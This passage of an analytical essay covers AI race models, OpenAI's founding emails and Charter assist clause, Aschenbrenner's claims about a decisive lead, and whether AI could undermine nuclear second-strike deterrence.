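| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the model, risk always falls as capability becomes more important to winning. When capability hardly matters, teams take almost no precautions, because cutting safety is the only way to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little benefit.

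Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

### Why more information can make things worse

In the model, the safest situation is one in which teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and on the enmity between teams.

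Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of 5 and 4.9. If each knows only its own capability, both consider themselves strong and take every precaution, so there is no risk of disaster. If they learn how close their capabilities are, the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

Knowing a rival's capability can also help. If two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.2, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, in case its rival is stronger than it really is. Once it learns that it is ahead by one point, it can take every precaution.

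As µ grows, the harmful cases eventually outweigh the others. When capabilities are private, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, which means every other team must be weak too, and that quickly becomes unlikely. When capabilities are public, even a strong winner can be dangerous if the second-place team is close behind.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy, which this result seems to support, can also destroy the trust that teams need to make agreements. The model does not include this effect because its teams choose a safety level once and cannot negotiate.

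### When the better team can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this with a chance of winning that depends on the lead in score and on the decisiveness of the race, m:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here exp is the exponential function. If m is 0, each team has a 50% chance of winning. A team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time if m is 6, and more than 99% of the time if m is 50. As m increases without limit, the model approaches the original one.

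More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting safety is more likely to win them. In a simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public information was more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness (m) was above about 6. The warning about knowing a rival's capabilities therefore applies only when decisiveness is fairly high. At lower levels, openness usually reduces the risk. Teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

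A DSA makes the prize enormous, but it does not by itself make a race decisive in this sense. If nobody knows which line of research will work, a small lead may still be a poor guide to who will win. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology gets closer and the remaining steps become clearer.

The missile race of the 1950s has been used to illustrate the value of openness. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid build-up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had 4. This shows that a country's false belief that it is behind can drive a race, but it is weaker evidence about safety, since it mostly concerns how many missiles each side built.

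Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each side's precautions remove only part of the risk, so both sides take fewer.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a closer race is not always more dangerous. In their model, states can wait until they understand a technology better before they use it. A capable state that is somewhat behind a bitter enemy may gamble on a dangerous version of the technology because it is unlikely to win otherwise. The risk can fall if that state catches up.

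### When rivals can see each other slow down

In the original model, a team cannot respond to what its rivals do. In two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, firms can watch each other and react, so information plays a different role.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each choose when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If both can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is too slow, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. But faster detection can backfire when the firms only partly trust each other, because it tempts each to wait for the other to stop first.

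A later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. If the risk beyond the threshold is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is not an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course. Between these extremes, racing and pacing (slowing down so that safety can keep up) are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

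In one example from this middle range, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down for a while against a rival that will race regardless. Its expected payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to keep the firm racing.

Pacing is harder to maintain if firms can hide new models until release, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a larger lead before its rival notices. This is consistent with the finding that ignorance is safest, which applies to a one-off choice where knowing how close a rival is can make a firm more reckless. Under pacing, restraint is less risky for a firm that can check whether its rival has also slowed down.

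### How much the prize contributes

Later models mostly support Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion that adding competitors is dangerous. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the share it puts into speed rises with the number of firms. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

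*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two causes of racing, the contest for the prize and the fact that each company bears only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative scenario, three competing companies get through the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference, averaged over the two orders in which one can remove the causes. Its share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is only 25%.

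These figures cannot establish how strong the real contest is, because Gan set the companies' sensitivity to the contest so that they would spend half their compute on research. They do show how a model can produce very fast racing even when the companies do not hate each other.

Gan also finds that companies would slow to the common limit if all of them published their discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead by speeding up, because they would all have the same discoveries. The public information in the original model is different, since a team learns from it how far ahead its rival is but not how to catch up.

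### Do people behave this way?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a simpler race on 338 people, matched in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

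Contrary to the main prediction, people facing a maximum risk of 90% did not play significantly more safely than those facing 60%. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. In an exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had chosen it. They also tended to choose it when they were behind, but that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

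Players' response to an opponent's unsafe choices fits a race to the bottom. But a setback in the experiment affected only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the original model affects everyone. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would risk others' safety in the same way.

### Useful precautions, gradual prizes and staying out

The model subtracts safety from capability, so it assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In a LessWrong discussion collected under *ai arms race*, a reader objected that an AI needs some safety to work well in the real world. Few customers would want an AI agent that deletes their files. Teams would guard against such failures even in a fierce race, so the model probably exaggerates how far safety would fall. The model applies better to precautions that customers would not notice, such as months of tests for rare but catastrophic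 failures.

The single prize at the finish is also unrealistic for companies that earn money from each new model. If profits grow gradually with capability, a company that comes a close second loses much less, and it has income to protect from a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh model profits this way in both their papers. But if AI can produce a DSA, gradual profits may matter little compared with what the winner gains at the end.

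Finally, the number of teams is fixed and teams give up nothing by competing, so even a team with no hope of winning has no reason to leave. Emery-Xu and colleagues also leave out the choice to enter, though they note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Models of a moratorium add a choice to pause. A leader might also offer a rival something in return for staying out of the most dangerous part of a race. In Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, the lagging country agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

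## OpenAI's founding and the fear of another company's dominance

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has promised to stop competing to build AGI if a careful enough rival gets close first. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and their colleagues founded it partly to stop Google, which had bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014. They feared what would happen if Google, or DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, controlled the first AGI. Musk later sued OpenAI, and many of the founders' private messages became public during the dispute. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them, but the record is incomplete because the two sides chose much of what to release and blacked out some passages.

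### The case for someone other than Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world.

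The argument resembles the case for racing China, with Google in China's place. It holds only if AI is inevitable, the newcomer would be a safer winner than Google, and the newcomer has a realistic chance of winning or of restraining whoever does.

In June 2015, Altman's plan for OpenAI was to build the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. Although the plan was meant to keep AI out of the hands of a few, five people would decide what to do when it was unclear how to empower individuals: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk agreed to all of it.

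Greg Brockman, another co-founder, put forward the other idea in March 2016, that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. This works only if nobody gets a decisive strategic advantage. If the first AGI gave its owner one, no one else could keep that owner in check, and OpenAI would have to build AGI first.

In February 2016, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He wrote that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The emails contain little evidence that Hassabis held such a philosophy. According to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026), Hassabis was more interested in curing diseases and making scientific discoveries.

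Musk also advised colleagues that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Overestimating rivals is dangerous in a race where developers cut precautions when a rival seems close, though the advice is sensible for a car company.

### An "AGI dictatorship"

By mid-2017 the founders thought AGI would need far more money than they were raising, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 and then secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, according to Brockman's messages, and initial control of the company. He said his control would soon shrink as the board grew, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence on a board of sixteen.

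Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September. They wrote that one of OpenAI's goals was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis might create one, and for the same reason thought it a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator. Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they replied that he might change his mind as the company made progress. Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would be much more important than any individual in it.

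Their argument applies to anyone who might control a decisive strategic advantage. The best time to limit that person's power is before the advantage exists, because afterwards nobody may be able to enforce a promise to share it. But that is also when the limits seem least urgent. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had nearly accepted Musk's terms because they were thinking about their own shares.

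The same email included questions for Altman about why the title of chief executive mattered so much and how AGI was connected to his political goals. Musk ended the discussions nine minutes after the email was sent and left the board in February 2018.

Refusing Musk did not settle who could control OpenAI. In 2023 its board dismissed Altman, partly over what former director Helen Toner called resistance to board oversight. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), reporting from the trial in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, write that Sutskever helped remove Altman but then supported reinstating him to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The board had the formal power to dismiss its chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, and Toner lost her seat.

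### How the assist clause would work

In April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow. Musk had seen a draft and replied, "Sounds fine". In the Charter, OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The word "unduly" leaves OpenAI to judge how much concentration is too much.

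OpenAI also feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. So it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

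To apply the clause, OpenAI's leaders would have to conclude that the rival had good aims, took safety seriously and would probably succeed within about two years. They would then have to agree with the rival on which projects to stop and what help to give, such as researchers, chips or unpublished discoveries. In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI wrote that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its own investors got nothing.

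The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much OpenAI's withdrawal from a race could help. Suppose a leader is 0.1 ahead of OpenAI and 0.4 ahead of a third team, and every team has an enmity of 1. While OpenAI competes, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If OpenAI withdraws, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which cuts the chance of disaster to 60%. OpenAI's help might widen the gap and cut the risk further, but the third team has not promised to withdraw, so it still limits how careful the leader can be.

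The clause covers only rivals that OpenAI trusts. In 2016 it would probably not have covered DeepMind, the company the founders most expected to win. It also applies only if the rival is ahead. In the model, races are most dangerous when two companies are nearly level, but then each can believe that it will finish first, so neither has to stop.

The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocating safety and good policy would not be enough. This reasoning has some merit, since a company far behind would have little influence and little help to offer. But the commitment makes OpenAI a close competitor until it withdraws. Brockman had tried to combine the two aims in a January 2018 email to Musk, writing that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race" and that it should also build a massive data centre and grow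 to 900 employees by the end of 2020.

### Whether a new competitor made the race worse

OpenAI's arrival affected pay immediately. On the day of its launch in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone joining. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Two months later Musk told Brockman to offer new recruits more, because without the best people OpenAI would "get whipped by Deepmind". Higher pay draws talent into the field and makes it more expensive to stay competitive.

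OpenAI also gave its competitors useful research. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump. Someone whose name is redacted in the court documents had warned Musk in January 2016 that publishing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer, but that openness helped with recruitment in the meantime.

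Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, was more worried in January 2018. He thought that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google and, if it kept publishing, might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. He favored attaching OpenAI to Tesla and using Tesla's revenue to catch up. The founders generally responded to signs of a worsening race by seeking more money to compete.

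OpenAI was probably too small to push Google very hard in those years. In 2017, OpenAI estimated that Google Brain, Google's main AI group besides DeepMind, had around 100,000 graphics chips, while OpenAI had 600. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant without a dramatic change and billions of dollars a year. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced the merger of Google Brain and DeepMind less than five months later. Google might have merged them anyway, but the timing suggests that OpenAI did push Google to move faster once ChatGPT succeeded.

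OpenAI's founding also led to further entrants. Seven of its former leaders formed Anthropic, similarly choosing to build advanced AI themselves instead of leaving it to others. Anthropic has defended this choice as a "race to the top". Musk founded xAI in March 2023, as OpenAI notes in its account of the dispute. Each group can believe it will be more careful than the companies already competing, but only one can be the most careful, and the most confident groups are also the most likely to enter. Concern about safety can therefore keep adding competitors, which increases the risk in most models of the race.

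The usual reply is that one unopposed company would have been worse. Musk testified that Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent", with nothing to counterbalance it (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with no rivals takes every precaution, but a real company might not believe in the danger at all, and researchers who disagreed would have no competitor to move to. Even if the company's AGI worked as intended, a few executives could end up with enormous power.

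Adding a competitor reduces the overall risk only if it lowers the chance that a developer abuses its power by enough to offset any added chance of disaster. In an invented example, a single developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and, if it avoids one, a 20% chance of abusing its power, so the chance of a terrible outcome is 28%. If a competitor raises the chance of disaster to 20% but halves the chance of abuse to 10%, the total is still 28%. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than dictatorship would want a larger reduction in abuse before accepting the extra competitor.

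A competitor can restrain the leader only by staying close to it, which also makes the race more dangerous. If the first AGI gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over even a close rival, the competitor adds danger without restraining the leader. The argument for adding a competitor is most persuasive for OpenAI in 2015, when Google had no comparable rival, and much less persuasive for later companies, because Google already had one by then.

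### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's case against OpenAI, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission, went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the jury rejected his claims because he had sued too late (Fortune, 2026). It did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

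In his testimony about the fight over control, Altman told the jury that the founders did not think AGI could be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. He said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* also quotes Altman as saying that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract to that effect. Altman had an obvious interest in this version of events, but the 2017 emails, written years before the lawsuit, support the general point.

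Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's lawyers paid $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, testified that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage and a growing lead. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his earlier testimony that Hassabis had worried about being in a race that the companies "couldn't pull out of". If this second-hand account is right, Hassabis, whom OpenAI's founders feared most, felt as trapped in the race as they did.

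In 2015, OpenAI's founders saw Google as a reason to create a nonprofit. Eleven years later, according to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had needed to move away from that structure to compete with Google DeepMind.

### Whether the Charter still binds OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the original nonprofit. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware agreed not to object if several conditions were met. One was that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Charter, including its assist clause, therefore still applies.

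Enforcing the clause would be difficult. Delaware's attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity, and could presumably challenge OpenAI for ignoring the clause. But the attorney general would have to show that a rival was careful, had good aims and was close to AGI, and OpenAI could dispute each of these judgements.

Whether OpenAI would leave the race could also depend on whether doing so counts as a safety issue. The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. They could weigh the losses to the owners of a company valued at $852 billion in May 2026 only if leaving were an ordinary business decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not publicly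 explained how it interprets "safety and security". In September the group asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the assist clause and to describe any preparations for using it.

Altman did not repeat the promise in a new statement of OpenAI's principles that April. He wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that OpenAI will resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He also expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such cooperation would be easier to put into practice than the assist clause, since OpenAI would not have to decide that a rival deserved to win. It is also a much weaker commitment, because OpenAI could return to competing once the problem was solved. The limits on AI capabilities that Altman and Brockman proposed in November 2026 would likewise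 let OpenAI stay in the race.

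## The claim that a few months' lead could win a war

*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, predicts that the first country with superintelligence will be able to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons, and that a lead of a few months might be enough. Aschenbrenner feared another country, whereas OpenAI's founders had feared another company. OpenAI had fired him that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says this was for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched the essays alongside an investment fund for AGI, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

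### From AI research to new weapons

The argument begins with the pace of AI progress, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) summarised when Aschenbrenner spoke there. The compute behind leading models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms added roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. In four years, OpenAI's models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. Aschenbrenner thought another jump of that size by 2027 could plausibly bring AGI.

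In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AGI systems then take over AI research. *Situational Awareness Summarized* reports his estimate that developers could run the equivalent of as many as 100 million human researchers, who might make a decade's progress in a year. At the past rate of progress, a decade of better algorithms would increase efficiency 100,000-fold, so superintelligence could follow AGI very quickly. This step looks less speculative than it did in 2024. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably visible already, because AI engineering now relies so heavily on coding agents.

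In Aschenbrenner's scenario, billions of automated scientists next turn to developing weapons and make a century of military progress in less than a decade. That pace would take an army from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to stealth aircraft a few years later.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much such a lead can matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had equipment 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition drove it out of Kuwait without removing Saddam Hussein, who stayed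 in power for another twelve years.

The Gulf War comparison is better evidence that a lead of years could win a war than that a lead of months could. If a century of progress took a decade, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 year technological lead in the Gulf War, but a lead of a few months would equal only a few years. Aschenbrenner's case for the shorter lead relies on a separate claim, that in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far beyond human level. The first superintelligences might then win before anyone had re-equipped an army, by hacking that shuts down the enemy's forces, small drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families, or new biological weapons. All of these need far less manufacturing than a new fleet or a missile shield.

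Aschenbrenner did not assume that the United States would have the lead. He thought China could build more power stations than the United States, because in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also expected China to steal algorithms from American companies unless they improved their security.

### Spending the lead on safety

*Situational Awareness* also argues that a lead would give developers time for safety work. They may have to slow down in the middle of the intelligence explosion, perhaps for six months, or move much of their compute from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead this way, but a country two months ahead would almost certainly race on. The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument, because the leader's safety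 level in it depends on the gap between the leader and the follower.

A country that pauses AI development to work on safety uses up part of its lead. If it is nine months ahead and pauses for six, it has three left. Anyone who believes that a few months' lead could win a war will see that pause as giving up most of a military advantage, and so will have a reason not to use the lead for safety.

Aschenbrenner considers a treaty on AI safety fanciful. He argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more, whereas a country that cheated on an AI treaty might win outright. He would instead wait until the United States was clearly going to win and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to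 interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of weapons.

Aschenbrenner expects China to accept the offer because it would know that it had lost. But China might realise this while it could still act, and he also expects the side that is behind to be strongly tempted to disable its rival's computers before the rival's lead becomes permanent. Like Musk's assurances to his co-founders, the promise of noninterference would also be hard to enforce once one side had overwhelming power.

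### Race language in Washington

American officials also talked about a race, though often for a different prize. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came closest to Aschenbrenner's position. In 2024 it proposed a Manhattan Project-like program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", opens with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The winner, according to the plan, will set global AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country could do all of that without being able to disarm anyone, so despite the word "dominance", the plan describes a large first-mover advantage rather than a decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

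Politicians used the race to justify taking more risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate, warned that a country behind on AI would fall behind everywhere. Technology lobbyists cited China when they asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Some of them presumably wanted lighter regulation anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the belief in a race changed their minds.

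CNAS reports that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley.

### Why nuclear weapons are the test

No lead in AI gives complete domination as long as a rival has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked.

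In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares old wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk has the advantage. He explains that before 1945, a country had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, and that nuclear weapons removed this requirement. North Korea has a tiny economy and 2% of China's population, yet its bombs make it quite secure against invasion by anyone.

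In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment discussed how a country might escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles the rival fires back. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably make it possible to disarm a nuclear rival, while Fearon thinks this is unlikely.

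### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far in it. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one could lose most of its cities.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warn that AI could produce a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how this could happen. Some satellites would use radar to look for the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Others would use lasers, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. The satellites would see each submarine only occasionally,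 so underwater drones would then follow it. AI could combine the faint signals. It could also do most of the engineering, making the satellites and drones cheap enough to cover the oceans.

The submarines' owners could counter this by jamming the sensors, sabotaging them or confusing them by playing underwater recordings of submarines. Fearon reports a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. That would keep enemy drones away, but a lake is a much smaller area to search than the ocean.

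Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. If that forecast assumes today's pace of research, a tenfold speed-up would reduce the 20 years to two. A temporary breakthrough has happened before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could never track them well enough to destroy all of them at once.

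### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they can move around and hide under bridges or in tunnels. AI has a better chance of finding these. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process, and pictures of the Chinese trucks are available because China parades them through Beijing. AI would only need to narrow down each truck's location to an area small enough for the attacker to bombard entirely with nuclear warheads.

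Many of the defences are cheap. A country does not need good AI to hang netting over roads, build decoys or drive its launchers faster. It can also hide the launchers at night or under cloud, though Pimpale points out that radar satellites work in both. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the side that is hiding more than the side that is searching. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* quotes his phrase for such an AI, a "fog of war machine".

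Even very good tracking leaves a serious risk. Suppose an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and each attempt is independent. The chance of destroying all 100 is only about 37%. At 99.9% each, it is about 90%, which leaves about a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The attacker also could not check these percentages beforehand, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on an enemy's actual arsenal.

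### Disabling command systems

An attacker might stop the order to use nuclear weapons instead of destroying the weapons. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit.

Winter-Levy considers cyberattack both the most plausible way for AI to matter here and the hardest to assess. Pimpale doubts that anyone could hack a country's warning systems outright. But he thinks AI like Anthropic's Mythos, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities, could help an attacker confuse or delay them. Missiles fired from submarines on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, so even a short delay would help the attacker.

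The defender can disconnect its most important equipment from outside networks. Fearon also suggests backing up encryption with printed tables of random codes, because even an AI that could break the encryption could not guess random codes that are used only once. The attacker could test its software only on a copy of the defender's network, and that copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's spying.

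Cutting off communication from headquarters may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed, and it may contain an order to fire. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack is therefore most useful for gaining time, perhaps minutes or hours, to destroy the weapons themselves.

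### Missile defence

*Situational Awareness* cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped a reported 99% of about 300 drones and missiles. That rate would not be good enough against a nuclear power. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* puts China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, and if 1% got through, six would explode.

Intercontinental missiles are also much harder to stop. They travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive in less than 30 minutes and can release decoys that look like warheads. Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the world. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 orbital interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean missile.

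The strongest argument that AI could change this is economic. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender can't afford to keep up. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, defence costs a tenth as much as attack. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

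The example needs the interceptor's cost to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but the forecast is for a tenfold cut, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold cut is ambitious. Two rocket companies that Pimpale looks at spend between 49% and 69% of their money on research and administration. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold, and the rest of the cut would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale argues that parts would get cheaper too, since a device that helps a satellite orient itself can sell for over $100,000 and contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

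A perfect missile shield would still not stop every bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo for attacking coasts, and Fearon notes that a country could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's cities in advance. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes an even more desperate option that requires no delivery, in which a weaker state threatens to ruin the climate for everyone by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own territory.

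### Whether the methods add up

The methods are more dangerous together than separately. A cyberattack could delay the response, a first strike could destroy most of the weapons, and missile defence would then have to stop only the few that were left. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers the combination plausible in general, but concludes that it would probably not work against China, because China has its own AI and could keep improving its forces. Russia has much less AI, and the smaller nuclear powers have fewer weapons to destroy.

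How much success an attacker needs is partly a political question. An attack that destroyed 90% of 600 warheads would leave 60. Most academics who study deterrence consider that outcome a catastrophe and the attack pointless, but American planners have long held that losing two cities is far better than losing twenty. Pimpale adds that very accurate missiles could use smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people in the target country instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to strike first.

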